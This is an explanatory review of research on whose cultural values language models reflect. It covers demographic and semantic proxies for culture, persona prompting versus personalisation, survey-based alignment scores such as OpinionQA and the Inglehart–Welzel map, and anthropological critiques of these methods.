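# Whose values language models reflect: names, languages and demographic labels as proxies for culture

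## What it means for a language model to reflect someone's values

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They produce text a word or a fragment at a time, following patterns learned from a vast amount of writing. People ask them many questions that have no factual answer, such as whether to leave a marriage, how openly to contradict a boss, or how much a government owes the poor. A reply to such a question usually leans one way, and people disagree, both between and within countries, about which way it should lean. Researchers therefore ask whose values a model's replies reflect. Their most common method is to give the model questions from an opinion survey and compare its answers with people's.

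The word "values" covers several things. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) distinguishes values (broad priorities a person holds across situations) from norms (expectations about conduct in a particular role or setting) and morals (judgments of right and wrong). If the question is whether an adult child should move home to care for an ailing parent, putting family first is a value, the expectation that the eldest should go is a norm, and the judgment that staying away would be wrong is a moral one. A chatbot's reply can mix all three. Dönmez and Falenska reviewed 281 papers on making AI behaviour socially desirable and found that researchers often don't say which of the three they mean, or for which population.

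Researchers can't put a culture into a prompt directly, so they use a proxy, which is something measurable that stands in for culture, such as country of residence. They also need a cue, the part of the prompt that points to a group: a name, a language or dialect, a stated identity, or earlier conversation. Suppose a researcher puts a Korean name in a prompt and compares the replies with a survey of people living in South Korea. The name is the cue and residence is the proxy, but they don't necessarily pick out the same people, since many people with Korean names live elsewhere, such as in Los Angeles.

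### How a model comes to express values

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, much of it from the internet. That text includes advice columns, sermons and forum arguments, and the model learns to continue any of them. Developers then train it further, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it is shown pairs of answers and learns to favour the one that a person or another model judged better.

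In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed small Llama and Qwen models through both steps. They defined a model's value on a topic as the average probability that its replies support, oppose or stay neutral on it, and tracked this with 550 questions on 11 topics. Their training data included WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, and Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. Neither was assembled to teach a view on immigration, but both changed how one Llama model replied on the topic. Training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral reply by 0.38, and that probability came close to its peak within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca made it more supportive of immigration and barely changed its neutrality.

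Preference training with a standard dataset moved these positions far less, because the preferred and rejected answers in such data usually take nearly the same stance. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that differed in stance, preference training could shift the model's values, so the choice of data matters at least as much as the stage of training.

A mild imbalance in the data can also become a stronger one in the model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took American survey questions from a dataset called OpinionQA and kept those on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They mixed the groups' answers in eleven proportions, trained models on each mixture, and computed an agreement score:

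agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ count the questions on which the model gives each group's majority answer. If 70 per cent of the answers in the training mixture come from one group, for example, amplification means an agreement score above 0.7. All five training sequences that Liu and colleagues tried amplified the imbalance on questions the training had covered. The effect was weaker on other questions, and letting the model reason before answering brought its score close to the proportion in the data. The models had seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The training examples also stated opinions outright, which ordinary training data seldom do.

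Only some parts of training push models towards the same values. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) reports that reward models, the programs that score candidate answers during training, favour secular values and values of self-expression. But *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models before and after instruction training on cases where a cultural norm conflicts with a person's own preference, and found no common direction. Llama moved towards allowing the preference, Qwen did so mildly, and DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards following the norm.

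### Three questions and one dilemma

"Whose values does this model reflect?" can mean three things. The first is which values the model expresses by default, when the prompt carries no identity information. The second is how well it answers as a member of some group. The third is how its answers change for a user identified as a member of that group. The last two involve persona conditioning, which means giving a model identity information. In persona prompting, the information describes a character the model is instructed to answer as. In personalisation, it describes the user, and the model adapts its answer to these stated or inferred details.

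For factual questions, it hardly matters whether a model plays a person, talks to her or talks about her. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether a 20-year-old American woman is old enough to drive. The answer should be the same in all three cases. The distinction matters more for questions about caring for a parent. Duties to parents are also a practical concern for people who build assistants. *CultureConverse* (2026), a set of simulated conversations for testing assistants in East and Southeast Asia, covers financial support, living arrangements and fitting a career around family needs.

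Someone might ask in English, "Should I move home to care for my mother?" and give no other information. The reply then shows the model's default values, or something close to them, because English is itself a weak cue about the person's culture.

Suppose a user called Kim Min-ji sends the same message. If the reply gives more weight to family duty, the model has personalised its answer. It has inferred a background from the name and treated that background as relevant, though the user asked it to do neither.

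If a user writes in Korean with no name attached, the reply may change because of a presumption about who the user is. It may also change because the Korean text in the training data contains different advice, and the reply alone won't show which reason applies.

Finally, someone adds the instruction "Answer as a Korean person would." This is persona prompting, and the model's reply portrays a Korean person. If the reply stressed filial duty, that would not be evidence that the model would give Min-ji the same advice.

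The closest measurement is in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), which put ten personal dilemmas to three leading models of early 2026. One concerned an eldest child with a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Averaged over all the dilemmas and models, the advice scored 4.23 for English prompts with no cue to the user's country, 3.98 for Korean prompts, 3.87 for Korean prompts that also named the user's country, and 3.77 for English prompts that named it.

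Different cues to the same country shifted the advice by different amounts, and all of it stayed on the individualist side of the scale. The differences are small, and each average is based on about thirty replies. The scoring prompt also included the person's country, so some of the shift may come from the judges' scoring rather than the advice itself. Jeripity Venkata did not test names or the instruction to answer as a Korean.

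### Whose answers serve as the yardstick

To say that a model's advice departs from what Koreans think, and not just that it is individualist, we need a reference population, the people whose recorded answers we compare with the model's. Cultural alignment is how closely a model's answers match those of a reference population defined by culture, usually a country. Usage varies, however, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term for a model's capacity to be steered towards a community's norms and values, which is closer to persona conditioning than to a match at any one moment.

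Most reference data come from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports that the survey has gathered the views of more than 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981. In each wave, national teams give the same questionnaire to people in their own countries. The seventh wave supplies most of the data used in work on language models. According to the World Values Survey documentation, interviewers in that wave mostly met people face to face, and each team had to translate the questions into every language spoken by at least 15 per cent of the population. An eighth wave began in January 2024; the World Values Survey (2025) lists family, religion, gender, political trust and migration among its themes.

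One of its questions is close to the dilemma about the parent. It asks people whether they agree that adult children "have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents", as quoted in *Family policy from a global perspective*. The World Values Survey (2024) file for South Korea holds 1,245 answers from 2017 and 2018. Before any weighting to match the whole population, 9.5 per cent agreed strongly, 48.8 per cent agreed, 31.9 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed, and nearly 10 per cent disagreed. In the World Values Survey (2023) file for China, 62 per cent agreed strongly and another 36.2 per cent agreed. A model that treated "East Asian" as one culture would get at least one of these countries wrong. For Europe, the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, reports that 84 per cent of adults in Russia accept such a duty, compared with 47 per cent in Germany and 21 per cent in Finland.

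The Korean figures also show how much a measure of national values depends on the choice of survey. In a 2022 Korean welfare survey, reported by Asia Business Daily in *"Parents Should Be Cared for by Children" Is an Old Saying*, only 21.4 per cent agreed that responsibility for supporting parents lies with their children, down from more than half fifteen years earlier. This survey differs from the World Values Survey in wording, sample and year, but a researcher could defend either as "what Koreans think". If a model told Min-ji that her duty to her parents was clear, its answer would fit the World Values Survey results but look out of date compared with the welfare survey.

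A person's general attitudes also don't settle what they would do in a particular case. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, who filled in a standard values questionnaire and then ranked the values that mattered to them in concrete situations. The questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values a person would rank higher about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The World Values Survey is a different questionnaire, but it probably has the same limitation, since someone may agree that children have a duty to care for their parents but be unwilling to give up a job to do it.

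Many researchers in this area suspect that models default to the values of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations. The psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan popularised the label in 2010. They argued that behavioural scientists drew most of their subjects from these populations, which are often unusual by world standards, and then generalised to everyone. Jeripity Venkata suggests that models inherit a similar skew from English-language internet text and from the people who rate answers during training. This is plausible, but the audit did not test it. The label is also coarse, since it fits both Finland and the United States.

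### Why one good result does not settle the rest

Wedgwood and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the different ways of asking. They gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, covering thirteen combinations of country and language. One version of the prompt used only the local language. The others added "I am from" the country (personalisation), "Answer as if you are from" it (persona prompting), or a question about how someone from there would answer (which they call forecasting). Persona prompting and forecasting both require knowledge of the group, but in forecasting the model predicts the answer without taking on the persona.

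Their score measures movement towards the survey. If d is the distance between two sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1, B the model's answer to the plain English question, R its answer to the altered prompt and H the distribution of human answers, then

directional alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

The figure is positive if the altered prompt brought the model closer to the reference population and negative if it moved the model further away.

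| Model | Language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if…" | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

GPT-5.4's answers began 0.343 away from the human answers, so forecasting closed about a fifth of the gap. When the user only named a country, the model's answers shifted by 0.166 on average but got almost no closer to those of people in that country, a much worse result than the forecasting result alone would have led someone to expect.

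The ranking of the models also changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was nearest to the survey answers both by default and when the user named a country, but it came last, narrowly, at forecasting them. A model can evidently contain usable knowledge about a population without applying it to a user from that population. A model whose default answers happen to be close to people's answers is also not necessarily good at predicting them.

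These results call for caution because the "I am from" prompt contains no instruction to adapt, so a small shift there may be appropriate. Every English prompt, including the forecasting version, also ended with an instruction to pick the option that "best matches your view" if unsure, which makes the versions less distinct. The score also measures only improvement. GPT-5.4 gained 0.010 for Great Britain, but Wedgwood and colleagues point out that countries like Britain needed a smaller and more selective adjustment, so the figure doesn't show that the model portrays Britons badly.

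Persona prompting can also produce a portrayal that fits a group's reputation better than it fits the group's members. Yao and colleagues asked participants what they themselves valued and what they believed their community valued. In nearly every culture they examined, the simulated members' answers were closer to participants' beliefs about their community than to participants' own values. If a model relied on such a portrayal to advise Min-ji, its advice would fit what her neighbours are supposed to expect of her.

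### Who needs the answers

Developers need to know a model's default values and how it personalises its answers, because most customers encounter both. They also need to know where in training a lean came from before they can remove it. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced mixture restored roughly equal agreement with both groups. A common form of preference training on the same mixture changed the models little.

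Auditors, whether regulators or outside researchers, want to know how a product treats people who haven't asked for special treatment. They would send the same question under different names and in different languages and look for changes in the advice. They would also have to count refusals, because a score based only on usable answers can make a model look better than it is. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave a usable answer to only 79 per cent of the forecasting prompts.

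Social scientists who hope to use models to simulate survey samples care about persona prompting and forecasting. For them, a model's default values are mainly a source of error because they bias every persona the model adopts. Others study the models themselves. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that such evaluation should describe which values a system enacts and leave aside which it ought to have. Wedgwood and colleagues interpret their own score the same way, saying that a close match with a country's survey answers doesn't make a reply right.

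Users have the most immediate stake in whose values a model reflects, but they are the least able to check. A user named Min-ji sees only her own reply, so she can't tell whether a user named Emily would have got the same one. If she suspects not, about all she can do is ask again under another name.

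## Deciding what will stand for a culture

An evaluator can collect far more replies than Min-ji can, but must first decide who counts as Korean. The usual choice is residents of South Korea. Speakers of Korean or people of Korean descent are also defensible choices, and each group includes people the others leave out. The evaluator must also decide what to ask about, because a model that correctly describes what Koreans eat at New Year may still get wrong what they think they owe their parents.

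### Choosing the people and the subject matter

Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, reviewed 90 papers on how language models handle culture and found that none tried to define it. Researchers had instead decided implicitly what counted as culture when they chose their data. Adilazuarda and colleagues treat these choices as proxies for culture and divide them into demographic proxies, which specify the people being studied, and semantic proxies, which specify the part of life they are asked about.

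| Kind | Proxy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Country | People living in Indonesia |
| Demographic | Language | Speakers of Arabic |
| Demographic | Religion | Muslims, where a researcher speaks of "Islamic culture" |
| Demographic | Ethnicity | The Maasai |
| Semantic | Food | How cooks adapt a Chinese recipe for English-speaking readers |
| Semantic | Kinship | Korean words for an older brother, which depend on the speaker's sex |
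| Semantic | Etiquette | How a guest signals, without speaking, that she has eaten enough |
| Semantic | Values | Whether adult children owe their parents long-term care |

A study can combine demographic and semantic proxies. When interviewers ask people in South Korea about the duty to care for parents, country is the demographic proxy and values are the semantic one. Names are harder to classify. Adilazuarda and colleagues list them as a semantic proxy, which makes sense if the researcher is studying how people name their children. But a researcher who types "Kim Min-ji" into a prompt is using the name as a cue to a group.

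Of the 90 papers Adilazuarda and colleagues reviewed, 37 used a geographical region as a proxy for culture, 35 used language and 17 used both. Of the 55 papers with a semantic proxy, 25 dealt with emotions and values, partly because surveys such as the World Values Survey offer ready-made questions. None dealt with kinship, although in many families who should move home depends on whether a person is the eldest son, a younger daughter or a daughter-in-law. Caste was also rare, which the reviewers thought was because Western debates about diversity had influenced the choice of categories.

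The count stops in early 2024, but researchers still use the classification. Under the annotation guidelines for *ExCAM* (2026), a set of measures of cultural awareness, a text is culture-related only if it contains a stated or implied demographic proxy from which a reader could infer the group.

### How good a proxy is a country?

In *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016), Taras, Steel and Kirkman set two conditions for using country in place of culture: values must be similar within countries and differ between them. Both can be expected to some extent because schools, laws and broadcasters are mostly national, and for most of history few people travelled far. But migration and shared entertainment weaken these influences, and many borders never followed cultural lines. Britain, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience.

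Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies that had used the psychologist Geert Hofstede's scales of work-related values. About 80 per cent of the variation in those values was within countries and about 20 per cent was between them.

To see what this means for individuals, suppose that scores on some value follow a bell curve in every country, and that differences between countries account for a fifth of the total variance. Take two countries whose averages lie one between-country standard deviation apart (the standard deviation is a measure of spread, and its square is the variance). A random person from the higher-scoring country will then outscore a random person from the other about 64 per cent of the time, so nationality predicts which of the two scores higher only modestly better than chance.

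Hofstede's own figure was even lower, with country accounting for 4.2 per cent of the variance in survey answers. Single answers are noisier than scores built from several, which may explain part of the gap. The scales also have well-known faults, since they came from a survey that was not designed to study culture. Even so, Taras and colleagues suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions or social classes than of countries.

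An obvious fix is to divide a country into regions. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked people from five regions of India about everyday practices such as gifts, weddings and festivals. For 132 of the questions, at least four of the five participants in each region agreed on an answer, but only 52 of these questions (39.4 per cent) had the same answer in all five regions. When asked about harvest festival games, for instance, participants from the South named jallikattu, a bull-taming contest, while those from Central India named kite flying. When a question mentioned no region, eight leading models chose answers from Central and North India 30 to 40 per cent more often than they would have if they had treated the regions equally.

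The 39.4 per cent figure probably underestimates how much Indians share. The researchers counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about festive clothing, and with five people per region, one unusual participant can affect the result considerably. The study also concerns practices, and values may vary differently. An evaluator who replaced "Indian" with "East Indian" would have much the same problem on a smaller scale, because participants in East India reached a consensus on barely half the questions.

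### What country explains about a model's fit

The studies above measure how people differ from one another. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) addresses language models more directly by testing how well a person's country predicts whether a model's answers resemble that person's. It uses the 2023–24 wave of the European Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes and living conditions, which has 50,116 respondents aged 15 or over in 29 European countries and Israel.

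Wightman and colleagues put 47 of the survey's questions to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, counting one Mistral model twice because they ran it at two reasoning settings. They asked each model every question 20 times, in English and without a persona, and took its most frequent answer as its position. They dropped the questions that any model failed to answer in all 20 attempts. They then scored each respondent's alignment with each model from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the person's answers were closer to the model's.

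Besides country, they looked at 15 socio-demographic factors:

- gender, generation, immigration background and whether the person felt part of the ethnic majority;
- education, occupation, main daily activity, household income, how comfortably the household lived on it, and money troubles in childhood;
- religious denomination, religiosity, interest in politics, type of neighbourhood and time spent online.

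Country alone explained 7.3 per cent of the variance in alignment scores for Mistral Large, 27.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15 and 22 per cent for the other models. The 15 factors together explained about as much as country did. Country and the factors combined explained between 27.8 per cent (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8 per cent (Claude Opus 4.7). Wightman and colleagues calculated these percentages on respondents they had not used to fit the prediction, so the extra factors did not raise them merely by fitting noise.

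Country therefore matters beyond differences in wealth or schooling. If graduates resemble the models more closely, a country with many graduates will score higher for that reason alone. To check, the researchers reweighted the respondents to give every country roughly the same social mix. The gaps between countries barely shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294. Something else about living in Sweden or Bulgaria, the countries at the two ends of the ranking, evidently moves people's answers closer to the models' or further away. It could be national politics or media, or differences in how people use an answer scale.

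The result also depends on what counts as a value. The full set includes policy questions, such as whether European unification should go further. On a subset of 21 questions about personal priorities, such as being rich or following tradition, country explained much less for most models. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader questions may partly measure a country's political climate.

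### What it would mean to match Polish values

If a company announces that its model "matches Polish values" because the average alignment score among the 1,442 Polish respondents is high, many Poles may still have given answers far from the model's. For most of the models in the study, country explained only about a fifth of the variance in scores. The standard deviation of scores within a country was 1.6 times that of the country averages for Claude Opus 4.6, and about 3.6 times for Mistral Large.

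They may not be a random selection of Poles, either. Across Europe, the models' answers were closer to those of people with more education and more money. They were less similar to the answers of respondents struggling on their household income than to those of comfortable ones, and Muslims had the lowest average similarity of any social group in the study. The claim about Polish values could therefore fit a lawyer in Warsaw better than an unemployed man in a small town, and the average would not show the difference.

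An average can also hide a complete split. Suppose half of Poles strongly agree that the government should reduce income differences and the other half strongly disagree. A model that strongly agrees matches half the country, while a model that picks the middle option matches nobody. Both get the same score, because it depends only on the average distance between the model's answer and people's answers.

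The remainder, though, is not the share of Polish culture that the model has missed. The percentages describe differences in alignment scores, not in values, so they can't be compared directly with the 80 per cent that Taras and colleagues found within countries. Two Poles can have the same score and still disagree, if their answers differ from the model's by the same amount in opposite directions. Some of the remainder is also noise, since people misread questions or would answer differently next week. Some reflects traits that the survey didn't record, or recorded badly (about a fifth of respondents gave no income). The company could fairly claim only that on these questions, asked in English, its model's answers were on average closer to those of people living in Poland than to those of people living in certain other countries.

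### The objection from anthropology

Researchers who add factors or divide countries more finely still assume that culture consists of things each person has and can report to an interviewer. Many anthropologists reject that assumption. The longer 2025 preprint of *Hire Your Anthropologist!* traces the disagreement to Franz Boas, who argued in the early twentieth century against describing a people by a list of traits. Later scholars emphasised how people interpret each other's actions and what they do in front of a particular audience. On this view, culture is something people practise and argue over, so a list of facts or an average opinion can't capture it.

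In the published version, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) applied this view to 20 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items for comparing models. They distinguished four ways of framing culture: as knowledge (which dish belongs to which holiday), as preference (what people approve of), as dynamics (how people create meaning in a given situation) and as bias (which stereotypes a model repeats). They found that most of the prominent benchmarks rely on the first two.

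AlKhamissi and colleagues identified six recurring faults and recorded them in a table of 21 benchmarks, although their text refers to 20. They marked six benchmarks for treating countries as cultures. SeaExam, for example, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. They marked 16 for letting a few annotators (the people who write or label test items) stand for a whole group. They picked the benchmarks by hand and don't claim that the sample is statistically representative, so the counts don't show how common each fault is in the field.

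Perhaps the most serious criticism is that the designers of six of the benchmarks treated the majority judgment as the correct answer. If 60 of 100 Koreans thought that the eldest child should move home, such a benchmark would record this as the Korean norm and mark a model wrong for agreeing with the other 40. An anthropologist would be at least as interested in the disagreement between the two groups, including who can get away with defying the rule and what excuses the neighbours accept. AlKhamissi and colleagues want benchmark designers to record such disagreements and to write scenarios with members of the community.

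*Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) extends the argument using the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's idea of thick description. In Geertz's example, the eyelid moves the same way in a twitch and a wink, but only the wink is a message, and an observer needs to know the setting to tell them apart. A thin description records the movement, and a thick one explains what it meant to the people involved. "Most Koreans agree that children should care for their parents" is thin because it leaves open whether someone who agrees is expressing love, repeating what one is supposed to say, or thinking of a brother who never helps.

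Orlowski and colleagues name three conditions for cultural alignment. The model must contain an adequate representation of a cultural context, with limits set by the intended use. It must be able to produce "thick outputs", replies that convey more than surface-level correctness. And the reply must respond to the cues and intentions in the user's prompt. If Min-ji asks whether she should move home, she may want a plan for moving, or she may want to hear that a good daughter can say no. A reply that suits one purpose could fail the other, even though her country and her words are the same in both cases. Orlowski and colleagues conclude that cultural alignment is a property of individual interactions, not of models.

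The example of Min-ji supports part of that conclusion, because no one can tell from a model's overall score whether it understood her. But evaluators can still learn something useful about models in general. They could collect several hundred conversations, ask the users whether the replies made sense in their circumstances, and compare two models on the answers.

Orlowski and colleagues recommend something close to this: feedback from culturally diverse users and ethnographic study of real conversations (ethnography is close, usually lengthy observation of people in their ordinary surroundings). A shorter commentary, *Taming Cultural Fractals* by Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, adds interviews and focus groups, and advises developers to aim at a narrow context such as Indonesian business culture or Vietnamese family dynamics. Both examples still begin with a nationality, which suggests how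 hard the proxy is to avoid. Neither text reports a trial of the method. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) proposes using thick description to represent varied cultural meanings on a large scale, but cost is an obvious difficulty because thick description depends on people's own explanations of what they do.

### Asking insiders what belongs to their culture

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, object to survey statistics on different grounds. They take a group's culture to be whatever its members regard as their own and as binding them together, which often has nothing to do with the class or education categories that survey researchers use. Their example is fado, a Portuguese style of song with admirers at every level of education. They add that scoring a model against survey answers implies that the model can handle at most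 one culture.

The fado example shows that all classes share some of their culture, but a survey could show the same thing if it asked about music and found no difference by education. The example gives no reason to think that attitudes to parents or to government are not part of culture. The complaint about a single culture has some merit as a criticism of tests of default values, but much less as a criticism of persona prompting, in which the same model can answer as a Pole and then as a Korean.

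Their alternative is more persuasive than the objection. Nine undergraduates in Portugal wrote questions that anyone who grew up there should be able to answer, such as who the first king was. The questions did not name the country, and the only deliberate cue was the use of European Portuguese. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 36 per cent on the resulting 327 questions, and 78 per cent when told to assume a Portuguese context. The same instruction made no difference on a second set, which the researchers adapted from an existing international benchmark whose questions usually name the country. Unlike the older kind, the new questions therefore show whether a model uses its local knowledge without a reminder.

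The low first score is partly due to the writers' guidelines, which favoured questions that ChatGPT and similar systems got wrong. The guidelines also required every question to have a single factual answer, which makes marking easy but excludes anything the Portuguese disagree about. The test is therefore open to the same anthropological criticism as the benchmarks it is meant to improve on.

MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Authenticity*, tried a compromise between insiders' accounts and statistics. They used answers to an open survey question that asked people in nine countries which "artifacts, practices or other attributes" they considered most important in their culture. A model sorted the answers into categories such as cuisine and customs, and the researchers compared the emphasis on each category in the answers with its emphasis in three models' descriptions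 of the same countries. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both now old, the match was worse for countries culturally more distant from the United States. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant trend.

The respondents could mention whatever they liked, but the question began with artefacts, which may have steered them. On average, architecture and physical spaces received 45 per cent of the labels, while values, norms and beliefs received less than 7 per cent. The researchers also averaged the answers by country, which again hid disagreement within each country.

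### Which conclusions each method permits

Defenders of surveys can point to concessions from their critics. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that surveys allow large-scale comparison and that nationality can remain "one layer among many". Adilazuarda and colleagues call the usual contrast between Western and other cultures sociologically problematic but useful in practice for showing where models fall short. Surveys also cost evaluators little, because someone else has already paid for the interviews, and they are more representative than nine undergraduates. Wightman and colleagues could weight their respondents to correct for people who hadn't taken part, and then calculate how far Poles differ among themselves. By reporting only averages, the evaluators discarded this variation, which critics accuse surveys of hiding.

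Some findings require comparable answers from many places, which an ethnographer working in one town cannot collect. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' estimates with survey averages for 150 everyday scenarios. After a correction for sampling noise, the models' estimates varied between societies only about half as much as the survey averages did.

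Wightman and colleagues cite a warning that value scales from the World Values Survey don't measure quite the same thing everywhere, and that comparisons are safest among advanced post-industrial democracies. A finding that a model is closer to Germans than to Swedes would therefore be more reliable than one that compares Germans with Nigerians.

A good survey can show that a model's answers to particular questions are closer to one population's than to another's, and which groups within a country the answers fit worst. Questions written by insiders can test whether a model knows what people in a place take for granted, and whether it applies that knowledge unprompted. Interviews and observation can show why someone found a reply wise or insulting, and can bring up considerations that no questionnaire included, but they can't show how many people would react the same way. For Min-ji's question,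 an evaluator might do best to start by interviewing Korean families about what decides who moves home. The evaluator could then survey a representative sample to find out how many people agree with them.

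## Comparing a model's default answers with survey data

After choosing a population and a subject, evaluators most often test a model by asking it survey questions without a cue to any group. They then measure how far its answers are from those of each reference population. If Finland's answers are closest, they report that the model's default values resemble those of Finns. Each step involves choices that affect which country is closest.

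### From answers to a score

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, developed a version of this procedure for the United States. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public and with 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

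A poll gives the percentage of people who chose each option, so the evaluator needs a similar distribution from the model. After a question with options A to D, a model assigns each letter some probability of coming next. Santurkar and colleagues kept only the probabilities of the answer letters and rescaled them to add up to one. If a company doesn't disclose these probabilities, researchers can ask the same question many times and count the answers. Some researchers take only the model's most likely answer, which takes fewer queries but doesn't show how the probability is spread across the options.

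Suppose a poll asks whether adult children should support their parents and offers four options, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The running totals add up the shares from left to right:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Share of model's answers | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Population, running total | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Model, running total | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
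| Gap between running totals | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

OpinionQA uses the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other, if moving all the answers by one step costs 1. On an evenly spaced scale it equals the sum of the gaps, here 0.6. The largest possible distance on four options is 3, when the whole population is at one end and the model at the other. Dividing 0.6 by 3 gives 0.2, so the similarity is 0.8. For a set of questions, with WD as the distance and N as the number of options,

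alignment = average over all questions of [1 − WD / (N − 1)]

The order of the options matters when comparing a model's answers with survey data. If everyone in a poll answered "a great deal", a model that answered "a fair amount" would be closer to them than one that answered "not at all", but a measure that ignores order would give both models the same score. Refusals don't fit into the order, so Santurkar and colleagues compared them separately. If the last option was something like "neither", they placed it at the average of the other positions.

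A model can score high and still match the population poorly. In the example, a model that always chose option 3 would score 0.77, almost as high as the model in the table, although it would reproduce none of the disagreement in the population. A score of 0.8 is also hard to interpret without knowing how people score against each other, so Santurkar and colleagues computed the same score for pairs of human groups. Most of the models they tested agreed with the American public about as closely as Democrats agree with Republicans on climate change, and all 60 groups were closer to the public than any model was.

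The comparison also depends on the measure used. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) found only a weak correlation between two common measures, mean-squared distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both treat each question separately, as the OpinionQA score does. If people who trust strangers are also more likely to sign petitions, a model could match the public on each question without reproducing that correlation. Libovický proposes an additional measure to check whether a model's answers to different questions are correlated in the same way as people's.

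The models tested in OpinionQA are long obsolete, but the results shaped later work. Base models, trained only to predict text, gave answers closest to those of moderates and people on lower incomes. The answers of OpenAI models with further training on human feedback were closer to those of liberal, well-educated and richer people. The gaps between groups were modest. Text-davinci-003, the most recent model, scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with the very conservative. It also typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option, so it gave the standard liberal answer without the variety of opinion found among liberals. On religion, its answers were closer to those of conservatives.

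### A place on the cultural map

To compare a model with the whole world, researchers often use the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. Each country is a point on it. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity and concern for well-being. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular-rational ones. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten survey items behind the map:

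- happiness, and trust in other people;
- whether more respect for authority would be a good thing, and whether the person has signed a petition;
- the importance of God, and pride in one's nationality;
- whether homosexuality is justifiable, and whether abortion is;
- an index of post-materialism, based on which national goals people put first, and an index of autonomy, based on the qualities they want children to learn.

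Principal component analysis finds the combinations of these answers that capture the most variation among respondents. The top two combinations are rotated to make them easier to interpret and become the axes. Each respondent gets a score on both axes, and a country's position is the average of its respondents' scores.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, placed five OpenAI models on this map, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They told each model "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", gave it the question and a scale, and asked for a number without reasons. They repeated this with nine other descriptions, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", for every model except GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could do so. They standardised the answers against those of human respondents,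 applied the same formula that places people on the map, and averaged the results. A model's distance from a country is the straight-line distance between their points on the map.

GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-3.5 Turbo was closest to Sweden, GPT-4 Turbo to the Netherlands, and GPT-4 to Australia. All five models leaned towards self-expression. They differed more on the vertical axis, with no trend over time.

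The two axes of the map that Tao and colleagues computed account for only 39 per cent of the variation in answers, and none of the ten items concerns duties to parents. A model's answers could therefore place it next to Finland, where few adults accept such a duty, even if it would tell Min-ji to move home.

The prompt also makes the result harder to interpret. It names no culture, but it tells the model to answer as an average human being, who would not answer like a Finn. The result may therefore reflect a mistaken estimate of how the average person would answer as much as the answers the model would give without a role.

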